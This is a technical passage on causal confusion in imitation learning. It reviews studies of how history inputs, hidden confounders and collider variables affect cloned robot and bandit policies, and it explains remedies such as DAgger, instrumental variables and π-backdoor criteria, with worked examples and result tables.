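If the expert programs used only the current state, the inputs were unconfounded in both versions. The gaps that closed with more demonstrations are consistent with limited data. Those that remained could be due to too little data, missing support or an unsuitable network, and this test can't separate these causes.

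Methods that trained on the learner's own states gave a clearer result. DAgger reached good rewards even with the past action as an input, although it needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. De Haan and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network learns to distinguish the policy's runs from the expert's while the policy learns to prevent this. On Hopper, this method needed about 1,500 practice runs, but adding the past action made no significant difference to its performance. The method never rose above chance on the Atari games, so the evidence from it is limited to Hopper.

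As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of the inputs, tried different subsets in the environment and kept the inputs that were associated with high rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, this needed only tens of runs to identify the true causes and drop the past action. The method is useful whether or not there is confounding, because rewards from the policy's own runs show which inputs lead to failure.

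Spencer and colleagues responded with their own cloning experiments and reported that plain cloning nearly always scored within the expert's margin of error. But the policies in the main part of their paper did not receive the past action, so their scores don't test the disputed claim. An appendix adds the past action as an input. Each policy learned from 25 demonstrations, and higher scores are better.

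| Task | Expert | Cloning without the past action | Cloning with the past action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

The past action made little difference on five of the seven tasks, including MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found harm. Spencer and colleagues attribute results like this to stronger optimisation and different networks, which supports their view that the harm is not built into the inputs. The average score fell by 13% on Ant and 17% on Walker2d, but scores varied so much between runs that neither drop is conclusive. The appendix has no results with the past action for Hopper or the Atari games, so it reproduces only part of the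 original comparison.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on a more realistic task in Grand Theft Auto, where history improved prediction but worsened driving. De Haan and colleagues note that the training data included deliberate disturbances of the expert, in the spirit of DAgger, so history hurt even though the policies had some recoveries to learn from. The comparison used one kind of network, and the game's navigation system may have relied on information that the policy lacked, so the results show that history hurt but not why. Wang and colleagues expected history to be very useful for methods based on planning or reinforcement learning.

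Wen and colleagues tested directly for copying of past actions. They used six simulated robot tasks and hid the velocities, so that a single frame was not enough to choose the right action. They cloned policies that saw two successive frames, then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the network's error was lower on the cloned policies' runs than on the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the error was 0.018 on the clone's runs, compared with 0.693 on the expert's. The clones earned the smallest share of the expert's reward in the tasks where their actions were most predictable relative to the expert's. Some cloned HalfCheetah robots never started to move.

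Even so, the second frame raised the average reward in five of the six tasks. The reward rose from −38 to 820 on HalfCheetah and from 363 to 592 on Walker2d. On Hopper, the gain was within the spread between runs. History therefore gave the policy both useful information about velocity and a harmful shortcut.

To remove the shortcut, Wen and colleagues trained the policy to discard information about the previous action that was not also information about the current one. On Hopper, this made the error on held-out demonstrations about ten times larger, but the average reward rose from 293 to 683. The average error was a poor measure of performance because it gave little weight to the few moments when the expert did something new.

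### Long histories in recent robot policies

In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested diffusion policies with longer histories. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, that fits the observations. History still often makes these policies perform worse, but copying alone no longer explains why.

In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated tasks. Older policies that output a single best guess were more predictable from their past actions than the expert was, as Wen and colleagues had found. For diffusion policies, measured predictability was 10 to 100 times lower than for the expert. These policies received 16 past steps but made too little use of them.

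Torne and colleagues' remedy, past-token prediction, is the reverse of Wen and colleagues'. It trains the policy to output its past actions as well as its future ones, which encourages the policy to keep information about its past actions. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, policies without a long history succeeded in 15% of runs on average. Adding history without past-token prediction reduced success to almost zero on three of the four tasks. With past-token prediction, the average was 70%.

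The two weaker kinds of policy also failed differently. Policies without history miscounted scoops or replaced the wrong object, while policies with history but no extra task fumbled grasps and placements. Merely repeating the last action would not explain this fumbling well.

Mark and colleagues tested whether policies represent their own histories correctly. In one simulated task, a robot has to enter the password 1112134 on buttons whose positions change in every run, so it must keep track of how many it has pressed. The researchers trained a classifier to read this count from the policy's internal features. The classifier was accurate on new expert demonstrations but much less accurate on the policy's own runs. Its error grew by a factor of 7.2 for policies trained to predict chunks of 10 actions, and by a factor of 2.9 for chunks of 50. Policies trained to predict 50 actions also succeeded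 more often, even when they carried out only 10 at a time.

They then trained the policy explicitly to track the number of pressed buttons, which is the information the task requires. Accuracy improved on expert demonstrations but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. The policy had learned a way of counting that worked only for histories like the expert's.

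This result points to missing support, which is also Mark and colleagues' diagnosis. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and careful demonstrators produce only a small fraction of them. Mark and colleagues propose keeping only a few key frames, such as those when the robot pressed a button. Runs that differ in incidental ways then give the policy similar inputs, so more of the histories it produces resemble the recorded ones.

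*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind. It covers nearly 200 policies trained on five simulated tasks, with varying amounts of data, networks and history lengths. On an easy lifting task, longer histories did no harm at any amount of data. On two harder tasks that don't require memory, long histories reduced success when data were scarce, and the drop shrank with more demonstrations.

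In another task, the robot must push a block to the centre and later return it to its starting side. Although this requires memory, policies with long histories did worse than policies with short ones when trained on half the usual amount of data. They did better with the full amount. When the policies with long histories failed, it was usually mainly because they couldn't push the block properly, rather than because they had forgotten where it started.

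The choice of network also mattered, since one common design often failed badly with long histories while another, trained on the same data, did well. These results match Spencer and colleagues' 2021 diagnosis. They also limit Mark and colleagues' conclusion, because a policy can succeed after seeing only a small fraction of all possible histories. Agarwal and colleagues achieved a high success rate on a version of a scooping task from Mark and colleagues' paper with 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 observations, although they used a different robot.

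The teams disagree on some details. All of Agarwal and colleagues' standard policies already predicted past actions, and some still failed. The team also found that part of the benefit attributed to past-token prediction came from freezing the image-processing part of the network after training it on short histories. Mark and colleagues, however, found that freezing this part made policies with history much worse.

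Better prediction doesn't guarantee better control. *WorldToken* (2026) trained policies with different history lengths on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. It reports the highest success rate at a history length of five, although prediction error kept falling with longer histories.

There is also some evidence that more demonstrations may not be enough. In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple policies to move to one of two goals after seeing the correct goal only once, at a random moment. Success fell as the required history grew longer and appeared to level off as the number of demonstrations increased. In their simulated and real robot tasks, a diffusion policy that received every past frame never succeeded, so they gave it a selection of spaced-out frames instead.

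If the demonstrator in the two-goal task started moving towards the goal only after it appeared, the full history contained every cause of the demonstrator's actions. In that case, confounding can't explain the plateau, and the network or its training is the more likely cause. But if the demonstrator knew the goal from the start, the goal was a hidden cause of the early actions, and the general result does not apply.

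## When a cause is hidden: how history can add or remove bias

The recordings discussed so far contain every variable that affects both the expert's action and something else. Real recordings often lack one. For example, a driver may have heard a weather forecast, or a pilot may be flying in wind that no sensor measures. Both sides in the dispute accept that such a hidden cause can create confounding, and members of both teams later studied it. When a cause is hidden, whether history helps depends on the graph and on which part of the history the policy uses.

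### Past actions as false evidence

Suppose the drivers in the recordings have heard the forecast and drive slowly on icy days, even where the ice is invisible. The policy doesn't receive the forecast, but it does receive the car's past actions. In the recordings, a driver who has been going fast probably knows that the road is dry, so past speed helps predict the driver's next action. When the policy drives, its own past speed is not evidence that the road is dry. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and points out that the policy could wrongly infer from its own fast driving that there is no ice.

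The forecast, θ, affects both the last action and the current one, which creates the backdoor path aₜ₋₁ ← θ → aₜ. The policy can't condition on θ, so the path stays open, and we should expect P(aₜ | aₜ₋₁) to differ from P(aₜ | do(aₜ₋₁)). Here a history input is confounded with the expert's action, and more recordings of the same kind will not remove the confounding.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting mistake a delusion. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings that don't show where the prize is until a box is opened learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model picks a box at random, it predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize. The correct probability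 is 0.5, because a random choice is no evidence of where the prize is.

A second example from the same paper shows how the mistake affects later actions. There are five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which is best, plays it with probability 0.6 and plays each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the first play is on machine 1. The probability that the expert would choose machine 1 next depends on who made that first play:

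| Result of the first play | The expert made it | The learner made it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Payout | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| No payout | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The middle column conditions on the first action, and the right-hand column intervenes on it. A cloned policy learns the middle column from the recordings, but the right-hand column is correct when the policy plays for itself. Before any play, the policy chooses machine 1 with probability 0.20. After it plays machine 1 and loses, that probability should fall, but it rises to 0.27. This is because, in the recordings, the expert's choice of machine 1 multiplies by six the odds that machine 1, rather than any given other machine, is the best, and a loss only divides those odds by three.

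A policy that treats its own past actions as the expert's repeats itself. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 plays for each method. The model that treated its own actions as the expert's settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. The model that treated them as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run.

Like the policy that saw only the dashboard lamp, this policy faces more than covariate shift, because the correct action probabilities also change. After a payout on machine 1, the correct probability of choosing it again is 0.51 in the recordings but 0.31 when the policy plays.

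Ortega and colleagues expect the same problem in language models, which learn from text by people who knew things the models cannot observe. They imagine a restaurant chatbot that wrongly announces that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but the announcement is still in the conversation and looks like evidence about the menu, so the chatbot repeats the mistake.

### A remedy that needs the expert

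Their solution samples each action from P(aₜ | do(past actions), past observations). To calculate this, we update our beliefs about θ using only what happened after each action, ignoring how likely the expert was to choose that action. We then average the expert's action probabilities over the possible values of θ, weighted by those beliefs. Equivalently, we can draw one value of θ from the current beliefs and act as the expert would if that value were correct.

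This calculation requires a model that includes θ. Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a network without one, which they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The network predicts the expert's next action from the history so far.
2. It draws an action from its own prediction, and this action enters the history.
3. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what it would have done.
4. Training raises the probability that the network gave to the expert's answer.

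The past actions therefore come from the network, which doesn't observe θ, while the correct answers come from an expert that does. The procedure closely resembles DAgger. A learner that already predicts the expert exactly gains little from DAgger when nothing is hidden, but when θ is hidden, the expert's answers are necessary even if the network is perfect and the recordings are unlimited.

The network can't get these answers from recordings alone. If it plays machine 3 where the recorded expert played machine 1, the recording doesn't contain what happens next. Switching to a recording that began with machine 3 doesn't help, because the best machine may have been different in that recording. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described training from recordings alone as an open problem.

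### Noise that affects two actions

An expert may also be unaware of the hidden cause. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, consider a pilot who tries to fly a quadcopter straight on a windy day. They agree with Spencer and colleagues that de Haan and colleagues' examples contain no confounder, and study a case that does. The recorded action is

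aₜ = π*(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

where π*(sₜ) is what the pilot intended and each u is an independent gust. Every gust affects two successive actions. The earlier gust, uₜ₋₁, changed the last action and so the current position, and it is still changing the current action. This creates the backdoor path sₜ ← aₜ₋₁ ← uₜ₋₁ → aₜ. The current state and the recorded action are confounded even though the pilot's intention depends only on the current state.

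A simple example shows how large the error can be. Let s be the quadcopter's distance to the right of its course, and let each action move it by that amount, so that sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁. The pilot always tries to halve the distance, so π*(s) = −0.5s, and each gust has mean 0 and variance 1. In a long recording, the variance of the position is 4 and its covariance with the action is −1. The best-fitting line for action against position therefore has a slope of −1/4 = −0.25, half as steep as the pilot's rule. When the quadcopter is to the right, a gust has often just pushed it there and is still pushing it right, so the pilot appears to correct less than they intend.

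A policy that steered by the fitted line would drift further than the pilot. In the same wind, its average squared distance from the course would be 8, compared with the pilot's 4.

Adding the last state and action to the policy's inputs would block the path above but would not solve the problem, because the last action and the current one are confounded through uₜ₋₁. The policy could estimate the gust from how far the last action departed from the pilot's usual response and include that estimate in its own steering, and the real wind would then push the quadcopter as well.

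Swamy and colleagues use history during training instead, as an instrumental variable. An instrument has to satisfy three conditions:

- It is independent of the hidden cause.
- It affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- It does affect the treatment.

The previous state, sₜ₋₁, qualifies as an instrumental variable in this graph because it came before uₜ₋₁ and influences the pilot's current intention only through the current state. In the quadcopter example, its covariance is 3 with the current position and −1.5 with the current action. Dividing −1.5 by 3 gives −0.5, the coefficient in the pilot's true rule. The finished policy doesn't need the previous state as an input.

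Swamy and colleagues propose two algorithms for cases where the relations are not linear. The first, DoubIL, clones the expert in the usual way, then uses this first policy and a simulator to generate a new current state from each recorded previous state. It pairs each simulated state with the expert's recorded next action and clones again. The simulated state doesn't contain the gust that affected the recorded action, so the two no longer share noise. In the quadcopter example, the second round gives the correct slope of −0.5 if the simulation uses the average action for each state. If it draws actions at random, the slope is only about −0.28, because the pilot never responded to the new noise in the simulated positions.

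The second algorithm, ResiduIL, needs no simulator. It trains one network to predict the policy's errors, meaning the gaps between the recorded actions and the policy's outputs, from the previous state. It also trains the policy to make those errors unpredictable. If the previous state still predicts the errors, the policy hasn't yet matched the pilot's rule.

On a simulated moon lander, both algorithms matched the expert's intended actions more closely than ordinary cloning did, especially with few demonstrations. On two simulated walking robots, both algorithms clearly outperformed cloning and nearly matched the expert when they had enough data. The experimenters added the noise themselves, in the form the method assumes.

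The approach requires that the noise be additive and that the expert not respond directly to the previous state, which would violate the second condition. This instrument may therefore be invalid when the expert uses history. If a gust lasts longer, the instrument has to be a state from before the gust began, and an older state usually predicts the current one less well. Swamy and colleagues prove that the performance lost is at most cκεT², where ε is the error measured in training, T is the length of the run, and c depends on the noise. κ is the largest ratio of a policy's true error to its measured error, and it grows as the instrument weakens.

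### History as a collider

History can also create confounding where there was none. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are hidden fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. The current state sₜ equals U₁, and the expert's action aₜ equals U₂. The policy can also receive a history input h, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match.

The only path between state and action is sₜ ← U₁ → h ← U₂ → aₜ, which has the same shape as the path through last year's scan in the drug example. Because h is a collider, the path is blocked if the policy doesn't receive h. The action is 1 with probability 0.5 whatever the state is, whether we observe the state or an experimenter sets it.

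Giving the policy h opens the path:

| State | History input | Recorded probability that aₜ = 1 | Probability if someone sets the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the recorded state shows that the first coin is 1, and h shows that the second coin is different, so the action must be 0. If an experimenter sets the state to 1, it no longer reveals the first coin, so we know that the coins differ but not which of them is 1. The conditional criterion therefore fails in every row. The joint criterion also fails in every row, because the action is also 1 with probability 0.5 if the experimenter sets both inputs.

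On held-out recordings, h would look extremely useful because it raises the accuracy of the best possible policy from 50% to 100%. The policy would stay that accurate in use as long as the state and the history input arose as they did in the recordings, because it could work out the second coin and act exactly as the expert does. The problem begins when something else influences the state, such as the policy's own earlier actions, so that the state no longer matches the first coin but the policy still responds as if it did.

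### History that reveals the hidden cause

In the slot-machine example, the history includes past actions, which mislead a cloned policy, and past payouts, which are real evidence about which machine is best. A learner that uses the payouts correctly can find the best machine and then play as the expert does.

A second 2022 paper from the same group studies such problems. In Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, a hidden context θ stays fixed throughout each run, and the expert knows it. After watching the expert, we should update our beliefs about θ by

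P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ π*(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ) P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, θ)

After the learner's own run, the correct update is

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, θ)

The difference is the factor π*(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The learner acts without access to θ, so its actions provide no evidence about θ. Behavioural cloning keeps this factor because it trains on the expert's runs. Methods that train on the learner's own runs can learn to leave it out.

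Swamy and colleagues tested both updates on a five-armed bandit, a set of slot machines like the one above, over 2,000 plays and 100 trials per setting. They varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. The learner with the second update matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. The cloned learner matched it in some settings and failed completely in others, with a sharp boundary between them. When it failed, it kept repeating its first random choice and was right in a fifth of the runs.

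The slot-machine odds may explain why the boundary is sharp. The apparent evidence from a choice multiplies the odds by six, and a loss divides them by only three, so even losing plays strengthen the delusion. If the feedback were right 90% of the time, a loss would divide the odds by nine, and losing plays would weaken the delusion. Cloning also tolerated less reliable feedback when the expert made more mistakes. An unreliable expert's choices are weaker evidence, and its runs are more like the learner's.

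Swamy and colleagues prove a matching result for long runs. If the history eventually reveals the context and the learner can recover from early mistakes, training on the learner's own runs can bring its average reward per step up to the expert's. Their guarantee depends only on the errors that remain late in the run, whereas the one for behavioural cloning adds up all the errors, including those made at the start, before the learner could know the context. They also show that behavioural cloning's loss is about that large in some problems.

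They then tested two simulated robots with a hidden target speed. One learner saw only whether it was currently above or below the target, and the other learned the target 200 steps into the run. Cloned policies performed worse on average when given the last five steps. Policies trained with DAgger did not decline sharply, and they eventually predicted the expert's actions more accurately with history than without it.

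DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions. Vuorio and colleagues use a three-part method that replaces the expert's answers with practice runs in the environment.

1. The learner explores, and a network learns to infer θ from how the environment responds. The exploring learner doesn't know θ, so its choices of action can't become false evidence.
2. The trained network infers θ for each expert demonstration, and a policy learns to imitate the expert given the current state and the inferred θ.
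3. In use, the network updates its estimate of θ after every step, and the policy acts on the latest estimate.

The paper also proves that demonstrations alone can be enough under strong assumptions. The hidden cause must stay constant within each demonstration, there must be infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, and each one must visit every combination of state and action infinitely often. We could then measure how the environment responds and how the expert acts in each demonstration. During its own run, the learner would compare the responses it gets with those in each demonstration, and copy the expert's behaviour from each in proportion to how well they match. This weighting avoids the problem of switching between recordings. The practical method explores because real demonstrations are finite and careful experts avoid many actions.

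On the slot machines, Vuorio and colleagues compared the exact conditional probabilities with those learned by a cloned network that received the full history. The network matched the exact probabilities almost perfectly and performed as badly as a policy that uses them. Because training data were also unlimited, neither scarce data nor a weak network can explain the failure. The network failed because it learned conditional probabilities instead of interventional ones. The method Vuorio and colleagues proposed closely matched the interventional probabilities and approached the expert's performance.

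They also tested three control tasks, which were a moon lander whose engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a walking robot with a hidden goal. Cloning with history did much worse than the same policy given the hidden variable θ. The new method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third. The experimenters had made the environments partly random so that the expert's actions revealed more about θ than the environment's responses did, which makes delusions more likely. If the responses reveal θ quickly, the two ways of updating soon agree and history does little harm. The method also doesn't help with states that the demonstrations never reach, and it assumes that the hidden cause stays the same throughout a run, which wouldn't be true of a patch of ice on one stretch of road.

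### A backdoor test for action and reward

The tests so far check whether the policy's inputs are confounded with the expert's action. Zhang and colleagues test a different pair, the action X and its unrecorded result, the reward Y. They call the expert's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy that matches the expert's distribution of rewards in every model that fits the causal graph.

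Their test for a single decision is the π-backdoor criterion. A set Z satisfies it if

- every variable in Z is one that the policy may use, which excludes anything the action affects, and
- Z d-separates the action from the reward in the graph without the arrows out of the action.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert is imitable if and only if such a set Z exists. The criterion requires that the expert's choice depend on nothing outside Z that also matters for the reward. When this holds, a policy that knows only Z can do as well as the expert by choosing actions at random according to P(x | z), the recorded probability of each action given Z.

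Zhang and colleagues show how imitation can fail with an example of cars filmed by drones. A human driver responds to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone footage shows only positions and speeds. In their numerical version, the expert always earns a reward of 1, while a policy that copies the recorded probabilities averages 0.5. Copying fails because the tail light affects both the driver's action and the reward, and the policy can't condition on it. If the light affected the reward only through the driver's action, copying would work, even though the policy still couldn't use the light.

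In both versions, nothing affects both the positions and speeds and the driver's action, so the policy's inputs and the expert's action are unconfounded. The two tests can therefore disagree, and they can do so in either direction:

| What the hidden variable affects | Are the inputs and the expert's action confounded? | Does the graph guarantee that imitation is possible? |
|---|---|---|
| The action and the reward | No | No |
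| The action only | No | Yes |
| The inputs and the action | Yes | Yes |
| The inputs, the action and the reward | Yes | No |

In the third row, the reward depends only on the inputs and the action. The policy reproduces how often each action occurs with each input, so it earns the same rewards as the expert, although it would respond wrongly if someone else set the inputs.

This difference also affects how to read the theorem on direct causes. Zhang and colleagues summarise it as saying that imitation is always possible if the expert and the learner share a policy space, meaning they choose from the same set of rules based on the same inputs. Their summary leaves out the theorem's other condition, that the action shares no hidden cause with anything else. The quadcopter pilot and a policy may both see only the position, but the wind still violates that condition.

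Being able to calculate an action's effect is not enough for imitation either. In another of their graphs, a hidden coin flip determines the expert's action and also affects the reward, while the action affects the reward only through a measured variable. The action's effect can be calculated, as with smoking and tar. But the expert's action always matches the coin, and a policy that doesn't have access to the coin succeeds only half the time.

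When the criterion fails, imitation may still be possible with more information than the graph contains. The instrumental-variable method relies on additive noise, an assumption a graph doesn't express. Zhang and colleagues also show that the recorded probabilities can sometimes make imitation possible.

### Several decisions in a row

In a sequence of decisions, the inputs chosen for one action can determine whether imitation is possible at an earlier one. Suppose a driver hears a forecast and chooses a speed at the first junction, then keeps that speed at the second. The road surface becomes visible between the junctions. Safety depends only on the surface and the speed at the second junction.

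A policy without the forecast has to guess at the first junction. If it then copies the driver's habit of repeating the last action, a wrong guess carries over to the second junction. The first guess no longer matters if the policy instead uses the road surface, which the forecast predicted. The policy should therefore replace its last action, which the driver relied on, with the road surface, a history input that the driver ignored.

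Kumor and colleagues, who analyse a graph of this shape, extend the test to such cases with the sequential π-backdoor criterion. It starts at the last action and works backwards. For each action, we redraw the graph so that all later actions depend on the inputs that the policy will use, and not on those that the expert used. The action passes if either

- its chosen inputs d-separate it from the reward in the redrawn graph, without the arrows out of the action, or
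- it no longer affects the reward, because later actions make up for it.

In the road example, the first action passes under the second condition, but only if the second action uses only the road surface. Kumor and colleagues prove that imitation is possible in every model that fits the graph if and only if some choice of inputs lets all the actions pass.

An older sequential backdoor criterion, designed for calculating the effects of several actions, is not enough. Kumor and colleagues give a counterexample whose graph passes that test but fails the new one. U₁ and U₂ are again hidden fair coins. The expert's first action equals U₁. A visible signal is then 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the expert's second action equals the signal. The reward is 1 if the two actions differ when U₂ is 1 or match when U₂ is 0. The expert always succeeds because its first action and the signal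 together determine U₂. A policy that can't see U₁ has to guess the first action, so that action and the signal no longer determine U₂, and the policy succeeds half the time.

### Long tasks in changing wind

The full sequential test is impractical for runs with thousands of steps. In their 2026 extension, Tagor and colleagues assume that confounding reaches back at most k steps and that the causal structure is the same at every step. They solve the problem exactly on a short graph of k + 1 steps, then apply that choice of inputs as a sliding window over the whole run. They prove that the window satisfies the sequential criterion if the short graph does and both assumptions hold.

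In the maze tasks, the ant robot's expert knows which way the robot's body is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Wind also makes the goal harder to reach. The compass is a collider on the path reward ← wind → compass ← orientation → action, so conditioning on it opens the path. The humanoid robot has a similar problem with ground tremors and a vibration sensor. The causal methods exclude the disturbed sensor.

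Tagor and colleagues combined this choice of inputs with two methods that also let the learner practise in the environment. SQIL rewards the learner for reproducing the expert's recorded steps, and IQ-Learn infers a scoring of actions that fits the expert's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal:

| Maze | Expert | Cloning with the sensor | Cloning without it | SQIL without it | IQ-Learn without it |
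|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

With the sensor, SQIL and IQ-Learn succeeded in at most 2.4% of runs in any maze. Removing the sensor greatly raised their success rates in both ant mazes and the medium humanoid maze. In the large humanoid maze, success was too rare for the differences to mean much.

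These results come from tests in which the wind or tremors differed from those in the demonstrations. Under the original conditions, SQIL and IQ-Learn scored about as well with the sensor as without it, and sometimes better. As in the coin example, an input that opens a collider path did no visible harm until the conditions behind it changed. The experiment supports leaving out a sensor whose readings will change in meaning, but it can't separate the effect of the open path from that of an unreliable sensor. The learner also never sees the hidden orientation, so the full criterion fails in the ant mazes, and a learner using the chosen inputs only approximates the expert's behaviour.

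Window length mattered too. In the large ant maze, the causal methods generally did best with 1 to 10 past steps, and most did much worse with none or with 100. At 100 steps, performance collapsed for SQIL and IQ-Learn but not for cloning.

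## Can demonstrations show whether confounding is present?

An engineer with a log of demonstrations usually doesn't know whether a cause is hidden. Pearl's criteria require either a causal graph or the probabilities under intervention, and a log contains neither. The engineer can estimate P(aₜ | sₜ) from the recorded states and actions, but needs a further assumption or an experiment to determine P(aₜ | do(sₜ)).

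### Why no statistical test is enough

A probability distribution describes how often things occur together under one set of conditions. Pearl points out that the distribution does not determine how those frequencies would change if someone altered the conditions. The definition of confounding involves such a change because it compares P(y | x) with P(y | do(x)). Pearl concludes that statistical methods alone cannot detect or correct for confounding.

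Pearl holds that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data can't test. A definition of confounding that uses only associations must therefore fail, because it would let researchers identify confounders from observational data, adjust for them and estimate a causal effect without making any causal assumption.

A longer log doesn't help, because more data doesn't make a causal assumption matter any less. Pearl's example of such an assumption is that a treatment does not change a patient's gender. By contrast, an analyst's initial guess about an ordinary statistical quantity, such as the car's average speed, stops mattering with enough data.

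### Two drivers who produce the same log

In the speed example, the driver responds to the car's speed and also tends to stay on the same pedal. Call this person the habit driver. Now suppose that someone else, the hill driver, produced the recordings. The hill driver never responds to the speed. The road runs downhill half the time, whatever the last action was, and no sensor records the slope. A downhill stretch makes the car more likely to be fast and the driver more likely to brake:

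| Last action | Road | Chance the car is fast | Chance the hill driver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Downhill | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Brake | Level | 0 | 0.42 |
| Not brake | Downhill | 1 | 0.58 |
| Not brake | Level | 0.6 | 0.10 |

These numbers reproduce the log from the speed example exactly. For instance, of the 400 slow moments that followed braking, 150 were downhill and 250 were level. We would expect the hill driver to brake in 0.90 × 150 + 0.42 × 250 = 240 of them, which is how many times the habit driver braked.

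The two drivers differ only if an experimenter sets the speed. The habit driver reacts to the new speed, but the hill driver ignores it and brakes with probability 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.66 after braking and 0.34 after not braking.

| Speed | Last action | Recorded braking rate | Habit driver, if someone sets the speed | Hill driver, if someone sets the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Brake | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
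| Slow | Not brake | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Fast | Brake | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Fast | Not brake | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Slow | Not an input | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Fast | Not an input | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

With the habit driver, speed and braking are confounded for a policy that sees only the speed, and adding the last action removes the confounding. With the hill driver, the recorded braking rates for speed alone are correct because the distortions from the hill and the last action happen to cancel. Adding the last action stops them from cancelling, so the recorded rates become wrong. Both drivers can produce the same log, so the log alone cannot show whether adding the last action corrects the rates or makes them wrong.

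This doesn't depend on the chosen numbers. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that for any causal model there is another that produces the same observational probabilities but different probabilities under some intervention. If the recorded variables depend on one another, the other model can use a single hidden variable that determines all of them.

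Even when a treatment and an outcome show no association, the data can't establish whether confounding is present. Suppose half the patients receive a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. In one model that fits these records, the treatment has no effect. In another model that also fits them, giving the treatment to everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters.

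### What a log can rule out

Some graphs have consequences that an analyst can check. If the driver is Markov and nothing is hidden, the last action doesn't help predict the next one once we know the whole current state. In the log above, at low speed the driver brakes 60% of the time after braking and 10% of the time after not braking. This rules out the simplest graph, but we can't tell from it whether the driver has a habit or the road has hills.

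Passing the check would be more informative. The last action affects the current state. If a hidden cause affected both the current state and the current action, the state would be a collider between that cause and the last action. Conditioning on the state would then open a path between the two actions, so we should expect them to be associated. If they aren't, we can infer that no such hidden cause exists, as long as no associations cancel.

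That condition is part of faithfulness, which rules out independences that the graph doesn't imply. Pearl allows for partial tests of this general kind. Statistical criteria usually can't replace the causal definition of confounding, but they can partly characterise what he calls a stable absence of confounding.

The check is also hard to do with camera images. No two frames are identical, so the analyst has to compare similar frames or model the state, and an inaccurate model can leave an association between the two actions that an accurate model would remove.

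### Trying to read the graph from MountainCar

De Haan and colleagues tried to recover part of the graph from recordings of MountainCar, namely which features of the current state cause the expert's action. In their graph, every misleading correlation between a feature and the action runs through the previous state and action. A feature should therefore be a cause exactly when it still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known.

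They measured this with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Zero means the two are independent.

| Feature of the current state | Information about the expert's action | The same, once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| One true cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| The other true cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| The last action (nuisance) | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

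The middle column doesn't distinguish causes from nuisance variables. All three values in the right-hand column are close to zero, and the largest is for the last action. Taken at face value, they imply that nothing in the state causes the expert's action.

The test fails because MountainCar is deterministic, which violates faithfulness. Among moments with the same past, each feature has only one value, so it can't vary with the action even if the expert responds only to that feature. The true values in the right-hand column should all be zero, and the small nonzero values shown are presumably estimation error.

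The test could work if random gusts made the car's speed vary among moments with the same past. But de Haan and colleagues point out that many realistic tasks have at least some deterministic features. For example, the frame of the car never changes in a driver's view, and a robot's goal often stays the same throughout a run.

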